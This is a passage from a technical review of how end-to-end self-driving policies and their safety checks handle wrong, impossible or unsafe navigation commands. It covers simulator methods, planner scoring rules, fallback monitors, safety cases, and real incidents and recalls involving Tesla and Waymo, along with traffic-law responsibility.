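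Xie and colleagues tried a preview based on the car's recent movement instead of the command, and it did worse on all three of their CARLA benchmarks. But this change removed both the second copy of the command and the preview of what would happen if the car obeyed. A better comparison would give the network the identified command as an extra input, without predicted scenes. If lane changes improved as much as with the preview, the preview would not be the cause.

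The preview contains some information about danger. The team trained a small network to detect hazards from the compressed scenes and tested it on 5,095 clips that began without one. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a clip in which a hazard developed than to one that stayed safe, so guessing would give 50%. The network reached 70–74% with the predicted scenes, compared with 63–68% with only the first scene and 72–79% with the real future scenes. But the world model received the movements that the expert had actually made, so the test doesn't show how well it predicts the result of a movement that the expert avoided.

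A world model trained only on expert driving has few examples of what happens after a dangerous manoeuvre. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) addresses this by including mistakes in the training data. Half of its simulated episodes interrupt normal driving with forced actions, such as an untimely lane change. It also simulates the result of every action the car could have taken at each decision.

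Jev-AD drives on motorways and receives positions and speeds as text, so it is not an end-to-end city policy. Every half-second it chooses one of five actions, such as "faster" or "left". In simulated merging, its collision rate was 26.0% without a preview of each action's consequences and 2.4% when a learned model provided one. A preview that assumed other cars would hold their speed and heading did almost as well, at 2.8%. Having a preview mattered much more than using a learned model to produce it, at least when the system had exact positions to start from.

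Jev-AD also distinguishes between refusing a request and delaying it, which SafeDriveVLA's fallback mode does not. It estimates the probability that a passenger's spoken request explicitly asks for a collision, harm to people or a traffic violation. It refuses the request if the probability is at least 80% and holds it for clarification if the probability is between 20% and 80%. A request that doesn't ask for harm but would be dangerous to carry out immediately passes this check, and the preview then delays it. In one replay of real motorway traffic, a passenger asked to move left while a car was approaching in that lane. Jev-AD waited 1.5 seconds and then moved left.

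Xie and colleagues list four limits in their work. The modes come from rules about movement instead of the driver's intention, and the test instructions come from fixed lists of phrases. The preview ignores the requested speed, so "speed up to 15 m/s" produces the same preview as "follow the road". The world model can also be wrong, so the predicted mode does not guarantee safety. The preview has a further limit when the signal is a target point. The program then takes the command from the route planner, so a point that is 3 metres out of place produces the same preview as an accurate one if the command is right.

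The driving network and the world model also use only a front camera, which doesn't show a car coming up from behind in the next lane, so an instruction to change lanes in front of that car would look safe in the preview.

### Labelling infeasible instructions in real recordings

The methods described so far rely on CARLA. *Cartender* instead uses Waymo's recordings of real drives, which can't be replayed with a different action. For each selected moment, a vision-language model proposes other manoeuvres and an instruction for each. A program turns the manoeuvres into paths and discards any that are physically implausible or too uncomfortable. Of 14,412 proposed paths, 8,974 passed, but the checks don't establish that these paths avoid collisions.

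Infeasible instructions are easier to handle because they need a label but no path. Two reviewers checked 228 of these labels and confirmed 202. If the other 26 were wrong, about one in nine of the checked labels would teach the policy to reject an instruction it could safely follow.

The labels train a gate, a number g between 0 and 1 that estimates how well the scene supports the requested manoeuvre. The policy produces a path by starting from random noise and adjusting it in many small steps. At each step it computes one adjustment without the instruction, v₀, and one with it, v₁, and then combines them:

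$$v = v_0 + g\,(v_1 - v_0)$$

The instruction has its full effect when the gate g is 1 and no effect when g is 0. The average gate value was 0.77 for feasible instructions and 0.31 for infeasible ones, but the two groups overlapped. When instructions with g below 0.5 were flagged as infeasible, 74% of the infeasible instructions were caught, but 23% of all flagged instructions were feasible.

With the gate, the policy carried out 14.18% of infeasible instructions, down from 53.36% without it. But the share of feasible instructions that it followed also fell, from 61.6% to 43.8%. The sum of the following and rejection rates, F + R, rose from 1.08 to 1.30, so the policy seems to have become better at telling feasible instructions from infeasible ones.

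A control experiment weakens this conclusion. *Cartender* also tried a constant gate, which weakens every instruction equally, whether or not the scene supports it. The average of F and R was 54.1% with no gate, 61.9% with the constant gate and 64.8% with the learned one. The constant gate therefore produced nearly three quarters of the learned gate's improvement. This may be partly because some feasible instructions match what the car would have done anyway, so weakening them does little harm.

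Whether the gate makes the policy worse at following instructions also depends on the test. On 200 pairs of opposing feasible instructions, the full policy fulfilled both instructions in 57.0% of cases, compared with 41.7% for a version without the gate, so the gate seems to have helped here.

These are all open-loop results on five-second paths. A turn that the car can't begin within that time counts as unsupported, so the gate may also suppress commands that arrive early. The car would then miss the turn unless something repeated the command later. The policy also gives no explicit signal when it rejects a command, so a passenger would find out only from the car's behaviour.

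### Reinforcement learning

Trial and error would seem well suited to wrong commands, since a simulator can issue as many as the developer wants. The difficulty is the reward. Suppose a policy gets α points for following the command and β points for driving safely, that obeying a certain command is unsafe with probability q, and that rejecting it is always safe. Obeying then earns α + β(1 − q) on average and rejecting earns β, so the policy does better by obeying whenever

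$$q < \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If the reward weights safety twice as heavily as following commands, the policy should learn to obey a command with up to almost a 50% chance of being dangerous. Lowering that limit to 1% requires weighting safety 100 times as heavily. But then a policy that ignores every command loses less than 1% of the available reward, so training provides little incentive to follow commands better.

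Developers can set this balance only if they score following and safety separately. *DriveReward* (2026) provides a model that scores paths on seven measures, including command following, safety and legality. Its dataset has 200,000 samples, and about 30% of the paths get a zero for command following. Such examples could help a policy learn to recognize disobedience, but a low following score isn't a reason to avoid a path when the command was bad, so the reward would also need to include whether the command should be followed.

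*Cartender* uses reinforcement learning in a more limited way, to improve how its policy ranks the 24 candidate paths it produces. The reward measures how well a path agrees with the instruction, and training multiplies each reward-driven update by g², the square of the instruction's gate value. A gate value of 0.77 gives a weight of 0.59, while 0.31 gives only 0.10. The reward therefore teaches the policy to follow feasible instructions, and the gate, which is trained separately on feasibility labels, rejects infeasible ones.

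### How the methods compare

Training on NavControl, the dataset of alternative commands by Wu and colleagues, is included for contrast.

| Method | Wrong commands in the training data | Effect on ordinary driving or command following | Evidence outside simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANDID | Turns commanded between junctions, missing commands | No separate measurement | None |
| Action Dreaming | Unsafe speeds and lane changes, deliberate collisions | Driving Score 84.41 → 85.07 | None |
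| SafeDriveVLA | None, but correct commands that the expert had to delay | 55.1% → 83.0% followed on empty roads, with larger speed errors | None |
| *Cartender* | Manoeuvres that the scene doesn't support | 61.6% → 43.8% of feasible instructions followed | Open-loop, on Waymo recordings |
| NavControl | None | 67.5% → 81.5% followed by TransFuser | Open-loop, on NAVSIM recordings |

No method covers every kind of wrong command. CANDID handles missing commands but has no examples with traffic, while SafeDriveVLA learns from traffic but never receives an impossible command. Combining them looks feasible because CANDID changes only the issued command and SafeDriveVLA adds only a "fallback" mode. For example, a frame between junctions with "turn left" as the issued command could get the label "fallback". Nobody has reported this combination, and the mode would still need to distinguish turns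 the car should delay from turns it should abandon.

The results in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. SafeDriveVLA has the strongest closed-loop evidence on unsafe instructions, and *Cartender* is the only one with a measured rejection rate on real recordings. Xie and colleagues did not run SafeDriveVLA on NavSim-C, their own benchmark of wrong commands on real images, because the model had been trained on simulated images from a single camera.

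*Instructions Before Actions* (2026) also uses recordings of real passengers. It compares the paths that driving models plan with and without a passenger's instruction, at 5,012 moments covering 135 instructions. It scores each path by its distance from the path the real car took, so the results show whether an instruction helps a model predict the drive, but not whether the model would reject a bad instruction.

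Training on examples of wrong commands may not always be necessary. The auxiliary-task agent of Carton and colleagues was trained without any, yet it drove unsafely on only 3 of 60 wrong commands. Still, a developer could easily add the most obvious missing examples, which are the impossible commands at NavControl's training junctions, and keep the human driver's path as the right answer. This would extend CANDID's relabelling to the junctions it had to leave out.

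## Choosing among candidate paths and checking the plan

A network trained with the methods above receives the command and also makes the final decision. Some designs put that decision elsewhere. A scoring planner rates thousands of ready-made paths, mostly for safety, and the command affects only part of the rating. Other designs add software outside the policy that can discard the command, reject the planned path or take over the driving.

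### How a scoring planner chooses

*Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) grouped 700,000 four-second paths from a driving database by similarity, reducing them to 4,096 or 8,192 typical paths. The planner can only output one of these. For every training scene, a simulation moved the car along each candidate path and computed NAVSIM's subscores, using the exact positions of the road edges and other vehicles. The network learns to predict these subscores from sensor data alone.

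This partly fills the gap that impossible commands expose in imitation learning, because the candidates include left turns in every scene and the simulation gives a zero to those that leave the road. With 103,288 training scenes in NAVSIM and 4,096 candidates per scene, each subscore has about 423 million labels.

NaviHydra, the planner by Wu and colleagues, also predicts NAVI, which is whether a path ends on the commanded route. It picks the path with the highest total

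$$S = 0.99\ln TTC + 0.90\ln DAC + 0.47\ln NC + 0.25\ln NAVI + 0.08\,EP + 0.06\ln C + 0.01\ln IM$$

TTC, DAC, NC, EP and C are the network's estimates of the NAVSIM subscores for time to collision, drivable area, collisions, progress and comfort. IM is the estimated probability that the human driver would have chosen this path. Wu and colleagues found the weights by trying many combinations.

Because of the logarithms, an estimate of 1 leaves a path's total unchanged, and an estimate close to 0 lowers it a lot. Halving the drivable-area estimate lowers the total by 0.62, while halving the route estimate lowers it by only 0.17. Resemblance to the human driver has little effect, since a path that is a thousand times less probable scores only 0.07 lower.

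Hydra-MDP's rule has no route term, which may help explain why the model ignored so many of NavControl's commands. Wu and colleagues' NaviHydra followed 87.6% of these commands when trained with the route estimate and 64.8% when trained without it. The estimate also raised its PDM score from 84.5 to 88.0, so following the route did not reduce safety in this comparison.

### Scoring an impossible left turn

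Suppose the command is "turn left" while the car is passing an unbroken row of houses. The table compares a path that stays in the lane with one that turns left. The estimates are invented, and the two paths have equal scores on everything else.

| Path | DAC | NAVI | 0.90 ln DAC | 0.25 ln NAVI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.98 | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.75 | −0.77 |
| Turn left, road edge recognised | 0.02 | 0.95 | −3.52 | −0.01 | −3.53 |
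| Turn left, paved forecourt mistaken for road | 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.46 | −0.01 | −0.47 |

If the network recognises the road edge, the left turn loses clearly, even though it matches the command. If the network mistakes a forecourt for road, the left turn wins. With these numbers, it wins whenever its drivable-area estimate exceeds 0.43, so the planner could choose a path that it rates as more likely than not to leave the road. This can happen because a weighted sum lets a match with the command make up for a low safety score.

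Only the NAVI estimates favor a left turn in this example, and they are wrong. No road leads left, so no path can end on the commanded route. The correct NAVI estimate is close to 0 for every candidate, and the route term would then cancel out of the comparison. NaviHydra has no training examples of impossible commands because NavControl contains only feasible ones. A developer could add impossible commands and label every candidate with a NAVI of 0.

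The command can also distort the safety estimates. Wu and colleagues feed it into the features of the scene and of each path, and the network computes every subscore from those features. Whether a path leaves the road does not depend on the command, but an unfamiliar pairing of command and scene could still change the network's estimate.

Errors in the drivable-area estimate also occur with ordinary commands. On NAVSIM's test set, the path chosen by the camera version of NaviHydra left the drivable area in 2.8% of scenes, compared with 0.2% for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner with error-free information about its surroundings. Picking the best of 4,096 total scores probably adds to the problem, since it favours paths whose estimates are too high. Li and colleagues raised the share of plans that stayed in the drivable area from 91.7% to 96.1% by changing only how they weighted the estimates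 when choosing a path.

NavControl tests only feasible commands, so it provides no direct evidence that scoring protects a car from impossible ones. The newer NavSim-C contains dangerous commands, but Xie and colleagues tested four vision-language-action models on it and no Hydra-type planners. The protection is therefore still only inferred from the scoring rule. Running NaviHydra on NavSim-C should take little work because NavSim-C uses NAVSIM's scenes and commands.

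### What the scoring rule covers

The rule should handle a pedestrian on the crossing well. A path that turns into the pedestrian gets low estimated scores for collisions and time to collision. Stopping before the junction avoids both penalties and loses at most 0.08 for lack of progress. The stopping path probably also keeps its route score, because it ends on the lane leading to the turn.

At a T-junction with no turn command, the planner has to pick one complete path, so it can't average left and right.

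Prohibited turns are the main weakness, because none of the seven terms covers signs or traffic lights. Li and colleagues also left out NAVSIM's subscore for driving direction because of an implementation problem, and NaviHydra doesn't have one either. If the command leads the wrong way into an empty one-way street, the safety terms do little to stop the planner from following it.

### Checks outside the policy

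A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and check its inputs or outputs. Each check depends on different information.

| Check | Wrong commands it can catch | What it needs to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command against map and camera | Impossible, some mistimed, banned turns if the map lists them | The car's position, the map, the visible road layout | Approves a bad command if map and camera are both wrong; rejects a good one if a van hides the side street |
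| Command against destination | Off-route | The destination and the remaining route | Approves a turn that is unsafe at that moment |
| Planned path against traffic law and collisions | Unsafe, and impossible once the plan leaves the road | Signs, lights, road edges, other road users | Misses whatever perception misses; may leave no permitted path |
| Second planner as fallback | Impossible, missing, unsafe | All of the above except the destination, and when to switch | Takes over too late or needlessly; may receive the same wrong command |

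### Checking the command before the policy receives it

The program that found NavControl's junctions already lists the open exits, which is most of the map work needed for the first check. A car could also list them while driving and withhold any command that has no matching exit.

Checking a command against the route planner's own map adds little, because the planner will not normally send the car down a road the map lacks. The check would still catch a passenger's mistake or a command that arrives after the turn. But it would approve a turn into a road that no longer exists if the map still shows it, and if the car's position is wrong, it would look up the wrong junction. The camera provides separate evidence of whether the road exists and where the car is. It may not show the opening until the car is close, so the check should hold an unconfirmed command instead of deleting it.

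Detecting an off-route command requires knowing the destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes checking whether a high-level command still allows the vehicle to reach its remaining checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget. Such a check could catch a "left" that leads away from the destination. Most earlier safety filters, according to the paper, look for collisions and road edges instead.

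### Checking the plan against traffic law

*SimLingo* reports that its model mostly follows instructions even when they clearly contradict the expert's driving, for example by accelerating at a red light. A red-light rule could prevent this without changing the network.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeAuto*, built a rule check for a language model that describes its next action in words before it predicts speed and direction. In the larger of their two experiments, the check works as follows:

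1. A detector looks for traffic lights and signs in the video.
2. GPT-4o sorts the model's sentence into one of 16 actions, such as accelerating, stopping or turning left.
3. The check compares this action with 35 logical formulas based on traffic rules, many of them from the California Driver Handbook.
4. If the formulas favour a different action, the check overwrites the model's choice and prompts the model again.

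Every formula f has a weight w that training sets, and the probability of an action a is

$$P(a) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_f w_f\, \phi_f(a)\Big)$$

where φ is 1 if the action satisfies the formula and 0 if it breaks it. One formula favours the action that the model proposed, so the traffic rules have to outweigh it.

Suppose "don't accelerate at a red light" has weight 4 and "do what the model proposed" has weight 1. The model proposes accelerating at a red light, and the only alternative is to stop. Stopping satisfies only the first formula and accelerating only the second, so stopping has probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e), or 95%. If the detector misses the light, the check treats both actions as satisfying the first formula, even though accelerating still violates it. Only the second formula then affects the choice, so accelerating has probability e/(e + 1), or 73%.

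Zhang and colleagues list this dependence on detection as a limitation. They report that the check corrected some unsafe actions even though the language model was already cautious. Their tests used recorded drives, and the model received video and the car's past movements but no navigation command. They also credit much of the gain in accuracy to another component, which looks up similar past drives. The experiment therefore shows that such a check can work alongside a language model, but not how many bad commands it would stop in a moving car. The check also assesses the action as described in words, so it could pass a lawful left turn even if the planned path clips the kerb.

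*AutoAgent0* (2026) lets the car follow a candidate path only if the path reaches a minimum PDM score. A similar minimum for the drivable-area estimate alone would prevent a high route score from outweighing safety, as it can in NaviHydra's weighted sum. With a minimum of 0.9, the planner would discard the left turn across the forecourt, whatever its route score.

A strict minimum may rule out every candidate path. *AutoAgent0* then brakes, and this braking does not have to pass the check. Stopping is reasonable beside a row of houses when the road behind is clear, but it is worse when the car is already halfway through a junction.

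### A second planner as fallback

The usual fallback design is Simplex. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it, a high-performance controller drives without a safety guarantee, and a safe controller that usually performs less well is ready to take over. A monitor switches control between them.

A monitor for wrong commands has to compare the planned path with the road and the traffic. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) tests a monitor that compares the path's direction with the current navigation command. If they conflict, CARLA's own rule-based driver, which has a detailed map and the exact positions of all other road users, can take over. This helps when the policy ignores a good command. But if the command is "turn left" beside a wall and the policy stays in its lane, the monitor would treat the correct response as a fault.

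False alarms also limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If it checks the plan ten times a second and wrongly rejects one plan in 10,000, it will interrupt the drive about every 17 minutes. In a city, each needless stop can cause a rear-end collision or block a junction.

A fallback that only brakes may also leave the car unable to finish its route. In CARLA tests for *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), researchers hid an obstacle from a learned driver, which hit it in every run. With a separate safety layer, the car braked, but the runs ended once it had stopped, so they don't show whether it could have continued. In a second simulator, the safety layer passed its information to a planner early enough to change the path, and the car finished its route in a significant fraction of runs.

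After stopping the car because of a wrong command, the fallback also has to cancel the command or request a new route. If "turn left" is still active after the car has braked in front of a wall, the policy may plan the same turn again.

### NVIDIA's parallel systems

In NVIDIA's production software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end system does the main driving, and a conventional safety system runs in parallel as a guardrail. The end-to-end side of NVIDIA's DRIVE AV platform runs Alpamayo, the vision-language-action model from the tests of opposing requests. A diagram by NVIDIA (2025) shows sensor data and navigation as inputs and either a "validated E2E plan" or a "fallback plan" as the output.

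If the end-to-end system and the conventional planner receive the same navigation signal, a wrong command reaches both. The conventional planner may still respond better, because it can apply explicit rules to the road and the traffic. According to NVIDIA's safety report, it also finds and scores a set of paths.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said at the CES trade fair in 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" switches back to the simpler system when confidence is low, according to TechInformed. This would help if a strange command made the policy uncertain, but not if the policy was confident and wrong, as the segmentation-input agent of Carton and colleagues may have been.

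NVIDIA also lists simpler protections among its rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning. Emergency braking could keep the car from hitting a pedestrian during a commanded turn, but it would not act if the car illegally entered an empty street. The CLA's system is driver assistance, so the driver remains the last check. The safety report describes returning control to the driver when conditions exceed the system's limits and making a safe stop in significant danger. These documents contain no tests with wrong commands and no figures for needless switches.

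### When the check makes the same mistake

A second system adds the most protection when it fails at different times from the first. In *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, NVIDIA describes the checks around Alpamayo as independent, and elsewhere it claims redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. But two planners running side by side can still fail at the same time. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what safety analysts have to examine before treating a fallback as independent, including shared sensors, power, processors, memory and timing.

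A check can be much less useful if it shares a sensor with the policy, as an invented example shows. Suppose the policy misses a road edge at 1 in 1,000 junctions and the check misses one at 1 in 100. If the errors are independent, both fail together at 1 in 100,000 junctions. If half of the policy's errors come from glare that also makes the check fail, both fail at about 1 in 2,000, so the check only halves the risk instead of reducing it a hundredfold.

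Li and colleagues found evidence of the same problem when they filtered a planner's candidate paths using the output of the perception network it was built on. The share of plans that stayed in the drivable area rose only from 88.8% to 89.1%, and the PDM score from 79.7 to 79.9. PDM-Closed, which had error-free information, stayed in the drivable area in 99.8% of scenes. The two planners differ in other ways, but the results suggest that good rules help little when they rely on the same faulty perception as the planner.

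### Safety cases for policies that take instructions

A developer who adds such checks still has to justify the claim that the whole system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument for that claim, with evidence for each part. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) contains a partial safety case for SimLingo.

The researchers began with a hazard analysis of nine situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. For each one, they considered what could happen if the car followed a dangerous instruction. The usual method covers only hazards, so they added "safe events", which describe the expected result when the car accepts a good instruction.

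The top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. Two of the claims beneath it are that the model rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. These correspond to R, the rate of rejecting commands, and F, the rate of following them. Yu and colleagues turned each claim into a template that other developers can fill in for their own systems.

The procedure takes the evidence for each claim in the argument from the system's own documentation and outputs, but this evidence is incomplete. *SimLingo* gives no success rate for rejecting unsafe instructions, and the model's later results on B2D-C suggest that it often fails to reject them.

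The safety case also specifies its context as the CARLA simulator with a camera as the sensor, so its evidence does not support a claim about a real street. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions to future work. Their two templates cover only the instructions a car receives, so a missing command would need a separate claim. If a developer adds an outside check to SimLingo, the safety case has to cover the combined system and include evidence that the check still works when the policy's perception fails.

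## Evidence from cars on public roads

The safety case for SimLingo covers only driving in a simulator. Public evidence about cars in real traffic comes mainly from regulators' files, recall reports and local news. These sources describe cars turning into oncoming lanes, going straight on from turn-only lanes and entering closed roads. They almost never include the navigation command the car had at the time, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the car followed a wrong command or mishandled a correct one.

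### The US investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and follows a route while a driver supervises. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating whether FSD breaks traffic law. The document that opened the investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.9 million cars and lists 58 incidents, with 23 people injured and none killed. Many of the reports concern red lights, where the route has no obvious role. The table shows the reports that involve a choice of lane or road. The crash reports are those that companies must file under a federal order.

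| What the car allegedly did | Crash reports | Complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered an oncoming lane during or after a turn, crossed a double yellow line, or tried to turn into a road past wrong-way signs | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Went straight on from a turn-only lane, or turned from a lane marked for going straight | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Some complaints allege more than one failure, so the rows overlap. The document doesn't give the car's route in any of these cases.

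The same manoeuvre can have opposite explanations when the route is unknown. Suppose a video filmed from the pavement shows a car going straight on from a left-turn lane. If the route led straight on, the car followed a command that was unlawful from that lane, whereas a careful driver would have turned left and found a new route. If the route led left, the car ignored a lawful command. The developer would have to make the car follow commands less strictly in the first case and more strictly in the second.

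The cause of a wrong-way turn is just as unclear. The map may have the wrong direction for a one-way street, or the command may come one opening too early, as it did for human drivers on the A5. The command may also be correct, and the car may turn onto the wrong side of a divided road.

The investigation also covers every version of FSD. Tesla replaced its hand-written city driving code with an end-to-end network only in version 12, so some of the complaints may concern the older design.

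By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, and that month it sent Tesla a list of questions. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks how FSD handles conflicts between the map and what the cameras detect. For each alleged crash, it also asks for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes the lane the car was aiming for. A car travels about 400 metres in 30 seconds at 30 mph, so the timeline is long enough to capture many late changes of route. NHTSA does not specifically ask for the route or instruction the car was following, but Tesla could include it because NHTSA also requests any other material details.

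Tesla's answers to NHTSA have come slowly. Tesla said in January 2026 that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, and could then process about ten incidents a week, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). In March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its own tests and software changes. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned the investigation in October 2026 but gave no outcome.

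NHTSA's *PE24031 Close Resume* records that a different investigation, into crashes in glare, fog and dust, has moved to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage. The upgrade is not evidence about wrong turns.

### Closed and flooded roads

The best-documented cases of driverless cars meeting closed roads involve Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis. Waymo's production software uses learned networks but isn't a pure end-to-end policy, so its cases show which situations arise on real roads but not how an end-to-end network would respond to them. Most of the cases also happened on freeways, where speeds are higher than in a city.

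NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, describes two groups of events. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones at the edge of a closed lane.

The cars' routes probably contributed to what happened in Phoenix. The road works were planned in advance, and a car rarely takes a freeway ramp unless its route leads there, so Waymo's planner may not have had data on the closures. This is an inference, because the report doesn't include the routes. The report does establish that the cars failed to recognise the signs, which could have led them to reject such a route.

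Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These faults would explain the events even if the route was correct. The freeway itself was open, so "continue along this road" could have been a correct instruction throughout.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and introduced new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned construction zones, which should prevent some bad routes from reaching the car. Because Waymo made both changes, we can't tell from later failures which one fell short.

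In November 2026 three Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. The company also suspended freeway service in other states, but its cars still drive on city streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

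The DMV also cited an incident in which police were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris. A Waymo approached the stopped cars, edged towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitated, and officers used their vehicles to block it. Potter adds in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the police had no contact with Waymo about the incident. A map could hardly have warned the car, because officers had just improvised the stop. The freeway route was presumably still right, and the car only had to wait.

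On faster roads, a Waymo that detected a potentially impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Better perception alone would not have solved this problem, because the car could detect the danger and still drive into it. In San Antonio, an empty Waymo entered a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports that the company then added more weather-related restrictions to its maps. These keep cars away from roads that Waymo expects to flood, but don't help with unexpected floods.

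### Wrong lanes and wrong-way driving in cities

The city cases more closely match what the simulator tests studied, but the evidence is weaker. A passenger in Tampa told WUSF, a local radio station, that his Waymo failed to make a turn for 30 minutes after a football game in October 2026. He called the company's support line, and just as someone answered, the car turned into oncoming traffic, then stopped without hitting anything. Waymo had not commented when WUSF published *University of Tampa students recall a Waymo ride gone wrong* (2026).

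If this account is right, the car first waited too long and then turned while it was still unsafe. Waiting for a crowd to cross is the correct response to an unsafe command, but after several minutes a careful driver would look for another way. The crowd is a plausible reason for the wait, but nobody has confirmed it. A remote worker may have prompted the turn, given the timing of the phone call, but that timing could equally be a coincidence.

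In June 2026 a driver in Inglewood, near Los Angeles, filmed a Waymo on the wrong side of a double yellow line in heavy World Cup traffic. The car then cut back into the correct lane in front of him. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane amid World Cup traffic* (2026) gives no cause. The car may have pulled out to pass a queue or to reach a turn lane.

*Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes the third case, in which a Waymo in Austin turned right into the wrong lane and left a Tesla Cybercab stuck between it and another Waymo. The right turn suggests that the route led right and that the car chose the correct road but the wrong side of it. If so, this was an ordinary bad turn, like those Gao and colleagues found in simulation when the commands were correct. But the command is unknown in this case too.

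None of these reports identifies a late route change as a cause. Such changes may still be common, because a bystander's video of a car swerving across a lane wouldn't show the message that prompted it.

### What companies publish about route guidance

Companies describe in general terms how their networks receive the route, but say little about what happens when it is wrong. Tesla wrote in its October 2025 release notes for FSD version 14 that navigation and routing are now part of the vision-based network, so that the car can handle blocked roads and detours in real time. The notes contain no test results. If the network can now change the route itself, a car at a closed street wouldn't have to wait for a separate planner to correct the command. The cause of a wrong turn could also become harder to find, because there may no longer be a separate instruction to inspect.

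Waymo has published a research model, EMMA, that takes simple commands such as "turn left" from a route planner, much like the CARLA policies. EMMA is not the software in Waymo's taxis. The Wayve and NVIDIA systems described earlier also take a navigation signal. The companies describe where navigation commands enter their systems, but not whether the car would reject a wrong one.

When a Waymo taxi can't determine how to proceed, it can request help from a remote worker through a service Waymo calls fleet response. According to a 2024 Waymo post, the worker can tell the car that a lane is closed or propose a path around an obstacle. The car's software evaluates the suggestion and remains in control of the driving. A proposed path is therefore another navigation signal, and it can be wrong if the worker misjudges a camera image. As part of its construction-zone recall, Waymo made more of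 this remote help available to cars that enter a closed freeway lane.

### Who has to obey traffic law

A bad route is not a general excuse for breaking traffic law. In the United States, who is responsible for a violation depends on whether anyone is supervising the vehicle. NHTSA notes that a driver using Tesla's FSD remains fully responsible for the car, including for obeying traffic law. If the car turns the wrong way into a one-way street, the driver is responsible even if the route led there.

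The manufacturer can still face a recall. NHTSA's investigation focuses on whether FSD makes unlawful manoeuvres so unexpectedly that the driver has no real chance to prevent them. For example, even an attentive driver may have only a second to react to a late swerve towards a turn.

States differ in how they enforce traffic law against driverless taxis, which have no driver to fine. Texas traffic law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator. California adopted rules in April 2026 that let police cite the company and let the DMV restrict part of a fleet's operations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The restriction has had the larger effect so far. The DMV's order took every driverless Waymo off the state's freeways, whereas Potter found no report of a citation for the Interstate 280 incident.

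In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a self-driving car only if it can travel "safely and legally" without human control. The Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a single wrong turn would not automatically disqualify a system. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, but regulators can penalise the company behind it. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

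European Union rules for approving fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require the driving system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. National law determines who is responsible for an offence. Compensation for injuries is covered by a new EU product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. The directive gives the supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a digital service that can count as part of a product, so a manufacturer could be liable for harm caused by a faulty data feed under its control.

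Under UN vehicle regulations, which many countries outside the United States apply, the duty again depends on the type of system. Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, requires the system to obey local traffic rules while it is active. Regulation 171, for systems that a driver has to supervise, leaves the responsibility with the driver.

A car that must obey traffic law must in effect reject unlawful commands, but that duty doesn't determine what the car should do instead. A Waymo that waits 30 minutes for a safe gap might not break any rule about turning, even though it blocks the street and strands its passengers.

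### Why incident reports give no failure rate

A failure rate would be the share of wrong commands to which a car responds unsafely. To see why the reports can't provide it, let N be the number of commands that a fleet receives and w the share that are wrong. Let u be the share of wrong commands that would lead to an unsafe manoeuvre, s the share of those manoeuvres that a supervising driver prevents, and r the share of the rest that somebody reports. The number of reports is then

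$$n = N\,w\,u\,(1-s)\,r$$

We can't work out u, the share of wrong commands that a car mishandles, from the number of reports a regulator receives unless we also know how often commands are wrong. Suppose a fleet receives 100 million commands, drivers prevent 90% of the unsafe manoeuvres and people report 20% of the rest. If one command in 10,000 is wrong and the car mishandles 10% of the wrong ones, the regulator would receive 20 reports. It would also receive 20 if one command in 1,000 is wrong and the car mishandles only 1% of the wrong ones.

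Even the number of reports involving wrong commands, n, is unknown, because the reports also include bad turns made after correct commands. Of the 22 reports of wrong-way driving in NHTSA's opening document, many or none could involve wrong commands.

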